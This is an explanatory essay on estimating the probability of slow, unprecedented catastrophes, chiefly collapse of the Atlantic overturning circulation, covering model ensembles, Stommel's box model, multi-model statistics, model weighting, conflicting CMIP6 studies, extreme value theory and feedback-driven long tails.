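# Forecasting rare, slow catastrophes with imperfect models and no historical precedent

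## What makes a slow, unprecedented catastrophe hard to forecast?

Some possible catastrophes would take decades or centuries to unfold and have never happened under conditions like today's. Candidates include the irreversible loss of the Greenland ice sheet and the failure of the Atlantic Ocean's main system of currents. Such events are called slow-onset because the full damage comes long after the cause. Governments planning emissions cuts, flood defences or food supplies would like to know how probable these events are. Scientists try to estimate this by running computer models of the Earth many times, studying the distant past, searching present measurements for signs of trouble, and asking experts for their judgement. They have applied all four methods to the Atlantic currents and got conflicting results, which makes the Atlantic a good case for comparing them.

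A weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% finds out within a day whether it rained. She can also check whether rain followed about 70% of thousands of such forecasts, and adjust the next one if it didn't. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, describe weather forecasting as close to interpolation, because past forecasts and outcomes cover situations much like tomorrow's. They argue that climate forecasting is always extrapolation, to a state of the system that nobody has experienced.

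Forecasters of a slow, unprecedented catastrophe have no past cases from which to estimate its frequency, no prompt feedback on their forecasts, and no model tested under the relevant conditions.

Insurers can price fire cover by counting past house fires, but there are no past collapses of the Atlantic circulation in a warm world with rising carbon dioxide to count. Rahmstorf's *Is the Atlantic Overturning Circulation Approaching a Tipping Point?* describes episodes of the last ice age in which vast numbers of icebergs slid off an ice sheet over North America, melted in the Atlantic and shut the circulation down. These episodes are possible analogues, meaning past cases similar enough in cause and conditions to test a forecast of a new one. But that ice sheet is gone and the climate is far warmer, so how much they can test is debatable.

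Feedback on a long-range forecast comes too late to improve the model that made it. A forecast for 2100 can't be scored until 2100, and modellers will have replaced the model many times by then. Even a partial check takes decades. Instruments have measured the Atlantic circulation continuously only since 2004. Keating's *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?* cites 2020 research that found scientists must wait until at least 2033 to confidently separate human influence from natural swings.

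Researchers can test the model against twentieth-century observations, but Stainforth and colleagues point out that past observations already guided the people who built it, so a good match is weaker evidence than it looks. A mismatch is still useful because it exposes a fault. But even if a model were known to be reliable for the twentieth century, that would not show it to be reliable for the twenty-first.

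### Randomness and ignorance

Randomness within a system and ignorance about it both make a forecast uncertain, and they need different remedies. We know the odds of a fair die, but no amount of study will let us predict the next throw. Weather and ocean currents are somewhat similar, because tiny differences in today's conditions grow until they determine what happens years later. Stainforth and colleagues illustrate ignorance with a driver who has spent his whole life in Spain and then visits South Africa. He may expect different speed limits, but it does not occur to him that cars there keep to the left, and more driving in Spain would not have taught him this.

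Modellers study the randomness with an ensemble, a set of model runs, called members, that differ in their starting state, their parameters, the model itself or the assumed future emissions. In the simplest design, only the starting state differs. In *AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G*, Romanou, Rind and colleagues (2022) ran a NASA climate model ten times under the same moderate emissions scenario. After 400 simulated years, the Atlantic circulation was still running in eight members and had shut down in two. The researchers traced the split to chance variations in the movement and melting of sea ice in the Irminger Sea, off southeastern Greenland.

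Two collapses in ten runs of NASA's model suggest a probability of 20%, but Esclapez, Jacques-Dumas and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models*, note that this estimate is quite uncertain and that only a larger ensemble can improve it. The standard error of a proportion p from n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 13 percentage points for ten runs and would be about 1.3 for a thousand. However, a thousand runs would give a more precise estimate only of the probability of collapse in NASA's model, and every run would share the model's omissions. Keating notes, for example, that the models behind the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, leave out the fresh water that the melting Greenland ice sheet adds to the North Atlantic.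 More runs would not correct this omission. It is a structural error, meaning that it comes from missing or wrong processes and that no choice of the model's parameters can remove it.

Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, split the uncertainty of a projection into parts that add up, at least approximately:

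total variance = internal variability + model uncertainty + scenario uncertainty

Climate scientists treat internal variability, the chance fluctuations in the climate, as irreducible once the influence of the starting state has faded. Scenario uncertainty concerns how much people will emit, and scientists assign no probabilities to it. Model uncertainty is the spread between differently built models. Improving the models could in principle reduce it, but progress has been slow. For global temperature and rainfall, Lehner and colleagues found more disagreement among the models of CMIP6, the sixth international round of coordinated climate model experiments, than among those of the previous round. Part of the increase is associated with the newer models' stronger average warming. The spread also doesn't capture errors that the models share, so models that all omit the same process can agree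 closely and all be wrong.

These problems are worst in the tail, the part of a probability distribution far from its centre, where outcomes are rare and the damage is greatest. Few model runs reach the tail, so the sampling error is large relative to the probability, and the processes the models leave out may be the ones that matter there. Averaging the runs does not help much either. In NASA's ensemble, the circulation kept working in eight runs and collapsed in two. The mean is a somewhat weakened circulation, which does not help a planner prepare for either outcome.

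### How the Atlantic circulation works

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. In the far north, cold winds cool the water until it becomes dense enough to sink to between 2,000 and 3,000 metres. Rahmstorf estimates that the AMOC moves one petawatt of heat through the North Atlantic, about fifty times the energy use of all humankind. Oceanographers measure its strength in sverdrups (1 Sv is one million cubic metres of water a second). The RAPID array, a line of moored instruments between the Bahamas and the Canary Islands, recorded an average of 16.9 Sv from 2004 to 2020.

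Salt matters here as much as cold, because salty water is denser. The subtropics lose fresh water to evaporation and the high latitudes gain it from rain and melting ice, so the North Atlantic stays salty only because the AMOC keeps bringing salt. If extra rain or meltwater dilutes the surface there, the water becomes lighter and sinks less readily, and the circulation slows. A slower circulation delivers less salt, so the northern water becomes even fresher and the circulation slows further. Oceanographers call this loop the salt-advection feedback.

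Whether the loop fades out or runs away depends on how it competes with temperature. The American oceanographer Henry Stommel worked this out with a thought experiment in *Thermohaline Convection with Two Stable Regimes of Flow* (Stommel, 1961). Marotzke (2026), in *Stommel's 1961 Tellus Paper on Thermohaline Circulation Stability*, ranks the paper among the seminal works of physical oceanography, though it was very slow to find readers. Stommel imagined two well-stirred vessels of water, one with warm, salty surroundings and one with cold, fresh surroundings. Heat and salt pass in and out through porous walls. A narrow tube joins the vessels at the bottom, and an overflow joins them at the top. Denser water flows through the tube at a rate proportional to the density difference, and the same volume returns over the top. The density difference therefore drives the flow, which mixes the vessels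 and reduces that difference.

Let y be the temperature contrast between the vessels and x the salt contrast, each as a fraction of the contrast outside the walls, and let f be the flow. When nothing is changing any more,

y = 1/(1 + |f|)

x = 1/(1 + |f|/δ)

λf = Rx − y

Here δ is the rate of salt exchange through the walls relative to that of heat, R is salt's effect on density relative to temperature's, and λ increases with the tube's resistance. Heat passes through the walls faster than salt, so δ is below 1. A fast flow therefore removes most of the salt contrast but leaves much of the temperature contrast, which keeps the flow going. In a slow flow, the salt contrast builds up and opposes the temperature contrast.

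With R = 2, δ = 1/6 and λ = 1/5, Stommel found three solutions. At f ≈ −1.1, the effect of temperature dominates, and cold water flows quickly along the bottom towards the warm vessel, much as in the AMOC (the minus sign only marks the direction). At f ≈ +0.23, the effect of salt dominates, and a weak flow runs the other way. The system returns to either of these states after a small disturbance. The solution at f ≈ −0.30 is unstable, so even a tiny disturbance sends the system away from it.

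As the tube's resistance gradually rises, the brisk flow weakens to a little under half its original speed. At a λ of about 1/3, it merges with the unstable solution and both disappear. Only the weak reverse flow remains, and the system jumps to it. Restoring λ to 1/5 does not bring the brisk flow back, because the reverse flow is also stable there. The brisk flow disappears at a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system's own feedbacks carry it to a different state.

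In more realistic models than Stommel's two vessels, researchers add fresh water to the North Atlantic very slowly and watch for the circulation to jump to its "off" state, in which it is weak and shallow or absent. An early comparison that Rahmstorf cites found two stable states in all eleven participating models, so they are probably not a product of Stommel's simplifications. The real threshold is much harder to locate. Modellers can tune a simple box model until it reproduces a complex one, but *Basin-Scale Nonlinear Dynamics of Thermohaline Ocean Circulation. Part I* (2026) cautions that the tuned parameters may be compensating for processes that the boxes omit, and that a good fit does not show that the same laws will hold as the forcing changes.

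### What counts as a collapse

An ocean takes a long time to change state, so the outcome can be settled well before anyone sees the damage. Commitment is the moment after which the outcome will follow even if its cause is removed. Esclapez and colleagues use a closely related test in their model. They stop the random disturbances at a chosen date, hold the added fresh water at its final level, and let the run continue. If the circulation then moves to the off state, it had already crossed the boundary by that date. Nobody can run this test on the real Atlantic. René van Westen, an AMOC researcher at Utrecht University, told Keating that in some simulations the AMOC might still be at 12 Sv in 2100 but already be collapsing.

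Partly for this reason, researchers do not all mean the same thing by "collapse". Many modellers use it for a circulation that has settled below a strength cut-off, which they set between about 3 and 6 Sv. Others use it for the start of the near-irreversible decline, which may come a century earlier. Niklas Boers of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research told Keating that a strength cut-off leaves open whether the circulation can recover, and van Westen objects that a shallow remnant can stay above 6 Sv while heat transport fails. The IPCC uses the phrase "abrupt collapse", and reserves "abrupt" for changes that take three decades or less. One team can therefore date a collapse to this century and another can find collapse unlikely before 2100 without contradicting each other, although researchers still disagree about much more than definitions.

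Scientists disagree less about the direction of the effects of a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) than about their size. Keating describes a 2025 study in *Geophysical Research Letters* that modelled a full collapse under medium emissions. In the model, the loss of ocean heat outweighed greenhouse warming in northwest Europe, and cold extremes approached −20°C in London and −48°C in Oslo. The IPCC considers a southward shift of the tropical rain belt very likely after a collapse, and weaker African and Asian monsoons possible. Research in *Nature Food* found that arable farming could cease across much of the United Kingdom. The damage could also spread to other parts of the climate system. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* reports that the AMOC is involved in 45% of the assessed interactions between tipping systems.

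### The same problem in societies and technologies

Societies and technologies can also drift for decades towards a state that nobody has seen. Suppose that a country hands more and more of its administration to machines over forty years, and that a forecaster is asked in the tenth year whether this will end badly. Earlier societies adopted other technologies in other circumstances, so she has no obvious set of cases to count. Her data come from before most of the change, and she will have changed her methods long before the outcome is known. Forecasts of slow harms from artificial intelligence have all these problems. There may be something like commitment as well, if people lose the skills or institutions they would need to turn back, though it is far less clear that a society has tipping points in Stommel's sense. Even a poor ocean model can rely on conservation laws for heat and salt,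 which will still hold in a warmer ocean. Social forecasters have no equally reliable equations for institutions or habits, and people may change what they do because they have read the forecast.

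## How does a set of model runs become a probability?

One run of an ocean model produces one possible history of the Atlantic, in which the AMOC either collapses or doesn't. To get a probability, modellers need many runs, a rule for deciding which of them contain a collapse, and some reason to think that the share of collapses is informative about the real ocean. Much of the disagreement about AMOC collapse is over what counts as a collapse and whether that share is informative.

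### What an ensemble varies

An ensemble measures only the uncertainty that comes from the factors its designers varied. When only the starting state differs, the spread among the members shows how much a single model's results can vary by chance. *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) reports that NASA's modellers took their starting states at 20-year intervals from the last 200 years of a 7,500-year simulation of the pre-industrial climate. Everything else was the same in every member.

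The amount of chance variation can change as the climate warms. *Wide range of possible trajectories of North Atlantic climate* used a large ensemble of another American model, CESM2, in which the spread in sea surface temperature in the northern North Atlantic more than doubled around the middle of this century. An ensemble big enough to describe today's ocean may therefore be too small for the ocean of 2050.

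Modellers can also vary a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its formulas. Most climate models, for example, divide the ocean into boxes too large to capture the swirling eddies that mix much of its water, so they use formulas to approximate the eddies' effects. In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, modellers run the model with many plausible values for these parameters. The results reflect uncertainty about the parameter values but not about the formulas, which are the same in every run.

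Researchers compare models from different institutions to gauge uncertainty in the formulas themselves. Fifty-three modelling centres contribute to CMIP6, one such collection of climate models. These collections contain whatever institutions with enough resources and interest submitted, and climate scientists call them "ensembles of opportunity". Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) stress in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that nobody designed them as samples.

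Finally, the same models can run under several emissions scenarios, which gives a separate probability of collapse for each scenario.

Large archives mix all these kinds of run, so a probability found by carelessly counting them depends on the mix. Under intermediate emissions, Drijfhout and colleagues found a shutdown in 2 of 14 runs of the NASA model and none of 5 runs of a sister model. Pooling the runs gives 2 in 19, or 11%. Averaging the two models' own rates gives 7%, and the results differ only because one model has more runs.

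### Counting collapses

Before counting collapsed runs, researchers have to choose a threshold, a place to measure the flow, and a deadline. In NASA's ensemble, the count depends heavily on the deadline. Orbe, Rind and colleagues report in *Atmospheric Response to a Collapse of the North Atlantic Circulation* that the ensemble's members diverged only after 2090, when the rise in carbon dioxide slows in that scenario. Eight members then recovered at different times, and the researchers compared the recovered and unrecovered members after 2400. A count in 2090 would have missed the divergence, and one made soon afterwards might have included members that were just slow to recover.

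*Assessing the probability of CO₂-driven AMOC transitions using a rare event algorithm* (Cini, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how the probability depends on the deadline. It uses a method that concentrates computing time on rare outcomes. In its simplified climate model under high emissions, an AMOC collapse is "exceptionally unlikely" this century, which in the IPCC's vocabulary means a chance of 1% at most. With the same model and emissions, the chance rises to 20% by 2150 and 95% by 2200.

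Once the event is defined, the simplest estimate of its probability is the share of runs in which it occurs. It occurs in two of the ten runs by Romanou and colleagues, which gives an estimate of 20%. The standard error is 13 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly −5% to 45%. This interval includes impossible negative probabilities because the approximation behind it is poor for so few runs.

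The exact 95% interval runs from roughly 3% to 56%, and covers the true probabilities that could easily have produced two collapses in ten runs. If the model's true probability were 2.5%, only about one set of ten runs in forty would contain two or more collapses. If it were 56%, only about one set in forty would contain two or fewer. A planner would treat a 3% risk differently from a 56% risk. With the 14 members that Drijfhout and colleagues counted, the estimate drops to 14% and the interval runs from 2% to 43%.

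The lack of a collapse in the sister model's five runs is weak evidence against a risk of this size. If the model's true probability of collapse were 20%, five runs would all avoid collapse about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A single run would have an 80% chance of showing no collapse.

These intervals reflect only chance variation within one model, so researchers also want results from many different models. But it is harder to say what population a collection of models is a sample of.

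### Two readings of a multi-model ensemble

Suppose n models each forecast the strength of the AMOC in 2100, and their forecasts have mean m and standard deviation s. Statisticians have interpreted such a set of forecasts in two main ways.

In the truth-plus-error reading, each forecast is the true value plus that model's own error, and the errors are independent and average zero. The models scatter around the truth like repeated measurements of a table. *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles* (2010) uses this set-up after adjusting for dependence between models. Its central premise, which it calls the "perfect ensemble assumption", is that an infinite population of models would have the true future climate as its mean. The variance of the estimate is then s²/n, where s² is the variance between models and n is the number of models, so quadrupling the number of models halves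 the margin of error.

In *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, Annan and Hargreaves (2017) consider estimates of climate sensitivity from 19 models in CMIP3, an earlier round of experiments. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the models' errors were independent in this sense, the true value would lie within 3.2 ± 0.3 °C with 95% confidence. The interval would keep shrinking as more teams built models, so scientists could predict the future climate as precisely as they liked without faster computers or a better understanding of the climate.

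In the exchangeable reading, the real climate is one more draw from the population that produced the models, so its statistics alone would not distinguish it from them. The best forecast is still m, but its variance is now s²(1 + 1/n). Adding models improves the estimate of the population but doesn't show where in it the real climate sits, so the variance never falls below s². The interval is wider than the truth-plus-error one by a factor of √(n + 1). For the nineteen models, this factor is about 4.5, which widens ± 0.3 °C to roughly ± 1.3 °C.

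The difference is even greater for a yes-or-no event. Suppose that 21 of 30 models show a collapse. If the real ocean is another draw from the same population as the models, its chance of collapsing is about 70%. The truth-plus-error view instead treats each model as imperfect evidence about a single right answer. Suppose each model is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. If the odds of a collapse start even, the 21-to-9 split multiplies them by (0.6/0.4)¹², or about 130, which raises the probability above 99%.

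The evidence is against the truth-plus-error reading. Annan and Hargreaves point to studies in which different models make similar errors in the same places. The average of the models is more accurate than most individual models, but it stays biased as the ensemble grows and does not converge on reality.

The exchangeable reading does better on this test but still treats the models as more like the Earth than they are. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) objects that it ignores the inherent differences between a computer model and the Earth. The Earth has real eddies and a melting ice sheet, and it isn't divided into grid cells. *Modelling Complexity* (2011) goes further and questions whether the mean of a multi-model ensemble represents anything well defined, since the models are not equivalent realisations of one random process.

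A compromise keeps the models exchangeable with each other but lets the real climate differ from all of them. *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction* (2021) sets out this approach, which it takes from work by Rougier and colleagues in 2013. For a single quantity, and in its simplest form,

model i = M + Rᵢ

real climate = M + U

M is what the models have in common, Rᵢ is what is particular to model i, and U is the discrepancy between the real climate and the models as a group. Adding more models improves the estimate of M but does not reduce U. The model runs also can't show how large U is, so someone has to estimate it from observations or supply it by judgement.

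### Thirty models that count as three

According to Abramowitz and colleagues, models resemble each other because research groups read the same papers, test against the same observations and borrow sections of each other's code. Some entries in the archive are close to duplicates. One study they review counted the components (atmosphere, ocean, land or sea ice) that models shared and found that even one identical component made two models' results measurably closer. Pirtle (2010) argues that agreement between models confirms nothing unless the models are independent.

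A simple formula gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that every model's error has variance σ² and that any two models' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r]/n

For independent errors it would be σ²/n. Setting the correlated variance equal to that of a smaller group of independent models gives the effective number of models:

n_eff = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

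With 30 models and a correlation r of 0.3, the effective number of models is 30/9.7, or about 3. With 100 models it is 3.3, and adding more can't raise it above 1/r, which is also 3.3. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 would raise the effective number for 30 models to nearly 8, so adding a few models built on different principles can raise the effective number more than adding many that resemble existing ones.

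The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the real one is difficult to measure. Errors that the models share do not add to the spread among them, so the variance among the models is, on average, only σ²(1 − r). With thirty models and r = 0.3, dividing that variance by 30 and taking the square root would understate the likely error of the mean by a factor of almost four. Researchers can estimate r for the past climate by comparing the models with measurements, but r may be different for 2100.

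The AMOC models have suspected errors of this kind in both directions. According to Drijfhout and colleagues, many have a salinity bias that makes the circulation too stable. The models also seem too sensitive to aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air that cool the climate. Future scenarios remove much of this pollution, and the models may simulate too much AMOC weakening in response.

An effective number of models describes how precise their average is, but it is also easy to misuse as a count of independent models. Other researchers had estimated that CMIP3 contained eight "effectively independent" models. Annan and Hargreaves work out what would follow if this were literally true. If each of eight independent models is as likely to err high as low, all eight fall on the same side of the truth once in 128 times. The models' range for climate sensitivity, 2.1 to 4.4 °C, would then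 contain the true value with 99% confidence, and so would their range for almost any other quantity. Annan and Hargreaves find this unrealistic, given the limitations common to all climate models. In the exchangeable reading, the real climate would be the highest or lowest of nine draws 2/9 of the time, so eight models would fail to bracket it in about 22% of cases.

### Weighting the models

A common rule of thumb is to take one simulation from each modelling centre and count them all equally. This "one model, one vote" rule is transparent and prevents researchers from favouring the models whose results they like. However, it gives good and poor models the same weight, and it counts nearly the same model twice when two centres share most of their code.

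Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to weight models by both skill and independence. In one widely used scheme, the weight of model i is proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's output and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. The sum runs over all the other models. The numerator gives more weight to models that match the observations better, and the denominator splits weight among near-duplicates. The researcher chooses σ_D, which sets how far a model's output can be from the observations before its weight falls, and σ_S, which sets how close two models' outputs must be for them to count as copies.

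In a set of three equally skilful models, two might be identical and the third very different. The denominator of the weight is then 2 for each identical model and 1 for the third, so the weights, scaled to sum to 1, are a quarter, a quarter and a half. If the identical models simulate a collapse and the third doesn't, equal voting gives a 67% chance of collapse and the weighted count gives 50%.

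But two models may agree either because they share code or because they are both right. Annan and Hargreaves warn that penalising similarity can discount good models relative to much worse ones. Abramowitz and colleagues suggest that models should be independent only where observations leave room for disagreement. For example, two models should not lose weight because they both use the established equations of fluid motion.

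A model's skill at matching past observations can also mislead, because it may depend on two errors that cancel now but may not in a warmer world. Abramowitz and colleagues also report a study in which selecting models by performance alone, ignoring their dependence, could produce a worse average than picking models at random, presumably because the best performers tended to be closely related. Whether measurements of the present ocean can identify which models to trust about its future is a large, separate question.

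According to the IPCC's latest assessment, quoted in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026), no universal and robust method exists for weighting a multi-model ensemble. Some economists conclude that planners should do without weights. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues for treating every credible model as possibly correct. Planners can do this, for example, with the minimax-regret rule, which needs no probabilities. For each model, they calculate how much worse each policy does than the best policy for that model, and then they choose the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest. The choice still depends on which models are included, and a single extreme model can determine it.

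### No collapse in 34 models, a shutdown in all nine

In 2025, two teams reached seemingly incompatible conclusions about the AMOC in CMIP6 models. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues found that the AMOC survived extreme forcing in all 34 models they examined. Six months later, Drijfhout and colleagues found that its deep northern part shut down in all nine models with high-emissions runs extending beyond 2100.

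| | Baker and colleagues | Drijfhout and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 34, with one run each | 10, in 20 combinations of model and scenario |
| Forcing | Sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide; in 7 models, also 0.3 Sv of fresh water added to the North Atlantic | Gradual change under high, intermediate or low emissions |
| When they looked | About 90 years after the change | Up to 2300 or 2500 |
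| What counts | Overturning falls to zero or reverses | At 26°N, less than 6 Sv at the depth of the twentieth-century maximum, and less than 2.5 Sv net northward flow below the surface mixed layer |
| Result | No collapse; after the quadrupling, flow weakens by 20–81% | Shutdown in 9 of 9 models under high emissions and 2 of 9 under low emissions |

Much of the conflict comes from definitions. If a 17 Sv circulation weakened by 81%, to about 3 Sv, Baker and colleagues would report a weakened AMOC, while Drijfhout and colleagues would probably report a shutdown. Studies also measure the circulation in different places. Baker and colleagues take the strongest overturning anywhere north of the equator and below 500 metres, while Orbe and colleagues measure at 48°N, where the flow in NASA's collapsed members falls almost to zero. Drijfhout and colleagues say their results are consistent with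 the finding that the AMOC does not stop completely.

Baker and colleagues explain that some flow persists because strong westerly winds over the Southern Ocean keep drawing deep water to the surface, and an equal volume has to sink somewhere else. Unless the Pacific takes over all the sinking, some must continue in the Atlantic. A Pacific overturning appeared in 91% of the models after carbon dioxide quadrupled, but it was too weak to replace the Atlantic one. This is a good argument against a flow of zero, but it is less reassuring for Europe, because a weak remnant may carry little heat. For a planner in northwest Europe, Drijfhout and colleagues' definition of a shutdown is more useful. In the shutdowns they studied, the northward heat transport at 26°N fell to between 20% and 40% of the value observed today, and the ocean north of 45°N released less than a fifth of its present heat to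 the air.

The teams also disagree less about this century than their titles suggest. Baker and colleagues conclude that a collapse before 2100 is unlikely, and they switch to a threshold of 6 Sv for this claim. Drijfhout and colleagues find shutdowns after 2100. They estimate that a shutdown takes 50 to 100 years to unfold, so a run that stops in 2100 can miss one already under way. Baker and colleagues' runs do continue until the flow has roughly levelled off, but with carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled from its pre-industrial level and held there. That is a greater shock than the high-emissions scenario, but the scenario reaches about the same level in 2100 and then goes well past it, so its forcing eventually becomes stronger.

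The probability also depends on which runs are counted. Baker and colleagues used every model that had done the quadrupling experiment and supplied the necessary data, but they took only one run from each, so their survey gives little information about how much a single model's results vary by chance. Drijfhout and colleagues could use only the models whose owners had simulated two or more extra centuries. Nobody chose those nine models as a fair sample of the rest, so a result of nine out of nine is less decisive than it sounds.

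Drijfhout and colleagues looked for an early sign of shutdown that they could apply to the models without extended runs. The AMOC went on to shut down in every extended run where it had fallen below about 10 Sv by 2100. Under high emissions, it fell below that level by 2100 in 57% of the models without extensions. Counting these as future shutdowns and adding the nine extended models gives a shutdown in 70% of all models. The same method gives 37% under intermediate emissions and 25% under low emissions.

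The paper's closing paragraph originally gave different figures (67%, 30% and 21%). A month later, Drijfhout (2025), in *Corrigendum*, confirmed that those were wrong and that the percentages in the results section were right. The corrected sentence still implies that a shutdown "occurs" by 2300 in 70% of the runs, but for most of the models behind that number, no simulation runs past 2100.

The 10 Sv rule is reasonable but based on few cases. In three extended models, the flow was still above 10 Sv in 2100 but later shut down, so Drijfhout and colleagues call the rule conservative. It would also have missed both collapses in NASA's ensemble, where the flow did not fall below 10 Sv until the middle of the twenty-second century. Under low emissions, the rule could instead predict shutdowns that don't happen, because the pressure on the circulation eases after 2050 and a weakened AMOC has a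 better chance of recovering. The extended models do not look very unusual. Under high emissions, six or more of the nine were below 10 Sv in 2100, compared with 57% of the others, though nine models are too few to be sure.

The published percentages fit a count of 21 models out of 30 under high emissions. The standard error would be about 8 percentage points if the models' outcomes were independent, and about 26 points if they had a correlation of 0.3. Neither figure accounts for errors that all the models share in representing the real ocean. Drijfhout and colleagues argue that the risk is now too high for the IPCC to keep treating a collapse as a low-likelihood event, but they also write that they cannot be certain whether the models' biases make them underestimate or overestimate the risk.

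## How is a risk estimated when few or no runs reach it?

A 1-in-1,000 chance that the Atlantic circulation will collapse would still matter to governments, but measuring it by counting collapses in model runs is very slow. If a model's true probability were 1 in 1,000, a set of 800 runs would contain no collapse about 45% of the time. When none of n runs collapses, the 95% upper limit on the probability is about 3/n, so modellers would need about 3,000 runs without a collapse to show that the risk was below 1 in 1,000. They would need about 100,000 runs to measure a risk of that size with a standard error of a tenth of its value. The detailed models in CMIP6 are far too slow for that.

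When few or no model runs reach an outcome, researchers can estimate its probability by extrapolating from milder extremes, deriving the shape of the distribution's tail from physics, or making the model produce rare outcomes more often and then correcting for the added frequency.

### Extrapolating from milder extremes

Engineers have long had to plan for floods bigger than any on record. In 1968, the US National Flood Insurance Program defined floodplains as areas vulnerable to a flood that comes once in 100 years on average (Lestang, Ragone and colleagues, 2017, *Computing return times or return periods with rare event algorithms*). Few rivers have records long enough to contain many such floods, so statisticians take a curve from extreme value theory, fit it to the large floods that did occur, and extend it to larger ones.

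Statisticians take all the values above a high threshold and measure how far each one exceeds it. For a very wide class of distributions, these excesses follow a generalised Pareto distribution more and more closely as the threshold rises. The chance that an excess is larger than x is then about

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape parameter ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is negative, no value can exceed the threshold by more than σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), so each step of the same size cuts the chance by the same factor. If ξ is positive, the chance falls more slowly than that, and very large values remain possible. If ξ is 1 or more, the tail is so heavy that the average excess is infinite.

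Small differences in ξ can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose that in a 2,000-year model run, the AMOC's yearly strength falls more than 2 Sv below its average in 100 separate years, and that σ is 0.5 Sv. The strength would then fall more than 5 Sv below average about once in 8,000 years if ξ = 0, and about once in 1,000 years if ξ = 0.2. If ξ = −0.2, it would never fall that far, because the tail ends at 4.5 Sv below average. Estimating ξ from 100 independent excesses gives a standard error of about 0.1, so if the best estimate were zero, the data would be compatible with all three values.

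A longer run would narrow the range, but it would not help if the catastrophe works by a mechanism missing from the data. In Stommel's model, the fast circulation recovers only from disturbances that stop short of the unstable state. An ordinary record contains only dips from which the circulation recovered. These dips reflect how much wind and weather disturb the ocean, and contain almost no information about the point beyond which the circulation would not recover.

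Cini, Zappa and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating AMOC tipping driven by internal climate variability*, found an example in a climate model of intermediate complexity, which simulates the ocean and atmosphere in less detail than a CMIP6 model. Using an algorithm that searches for rare outcomes, they produced slowdowns far beyond anything in a 2,000-year control run under present-day conditions. Unusual winds started the slowdowns. Deep mixing in the Labrador Sea then stopped completely, which kept the circulation weak. In some cases the circulation went on to collapse and showed no sign of recovery over several centuries. A tail fitted to the control run would have been based on plenty of data about the winds but little or none about the loss of mixing that kept the AMOC weak.

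Large dips can also be harmless. Castellana, Baars and colleagues (2019) point out in *Transition Probabilities of Noise-induced Transitions of the Atlantic Ocean Circulation* that the measured AMOC fell nearly to zero for short intervals around the end of 2009, and it recovered. Extreme value theory can be used to estimate how often such dips occur, as long as conditions stay similar or change in ways statisticians can model. Estimating the chance of a lasting collapse requires some knowledge of the feedbacks.

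### How feedback makes a long tail

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, tried to explain why estimates of climate sensitivity had a long upper tail that thirty years of research had barely shortened. With no feedbacks, a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees, the total is 1.2 × (1 + f + f² + …), which adds up to

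warming = 1.2/(1 − f)

as long as f is below 1. For illustration, Roe and Baker gave f a normal distribution with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, typical of the values that researchers had obtained from climate models.

| f | Warming | Chance of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 2.5 °C | 84% |
| 0.65 | 3.4 °C | 50% |
| 0.78 | 5.5 °C | 16% |
| 0.91 | 13 °C | 2% |

Each step increases f by 0.13, but the warming rises by about 0.9 °C, then 2 °C, then almost 8 °C. Symmetric uncertainty about the feedback therefore becomes lopsided uncertainty about the warming. The long tail appears whenever the feedbacks add up to a large positive number that nobody knows exactly, even without any exotic process or chaos in the climate.

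Roe and Baker also argued that foreseeable improvements in measuring the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range. With a mean f of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.20, their formula gives an 18% chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C. Halving the standard deviation to 0.10 still gives 18%. Warming above 8 °C becomes less likely, but much of its probability moves into this interval and offsets the probability that shifts from the interval to below 4.5 °C.

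This result holds only over a limited range. Another halving, to 0.05, reduces the chance to about 5%. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) replied in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable* that sensitivity is not so unpredictable even on Roe and Baker's own assumptions. A climate researcher had already questioned, in the blog post *roe and baker* (2007), whether anyone could take proper account of the evidence and still get a significant tail.

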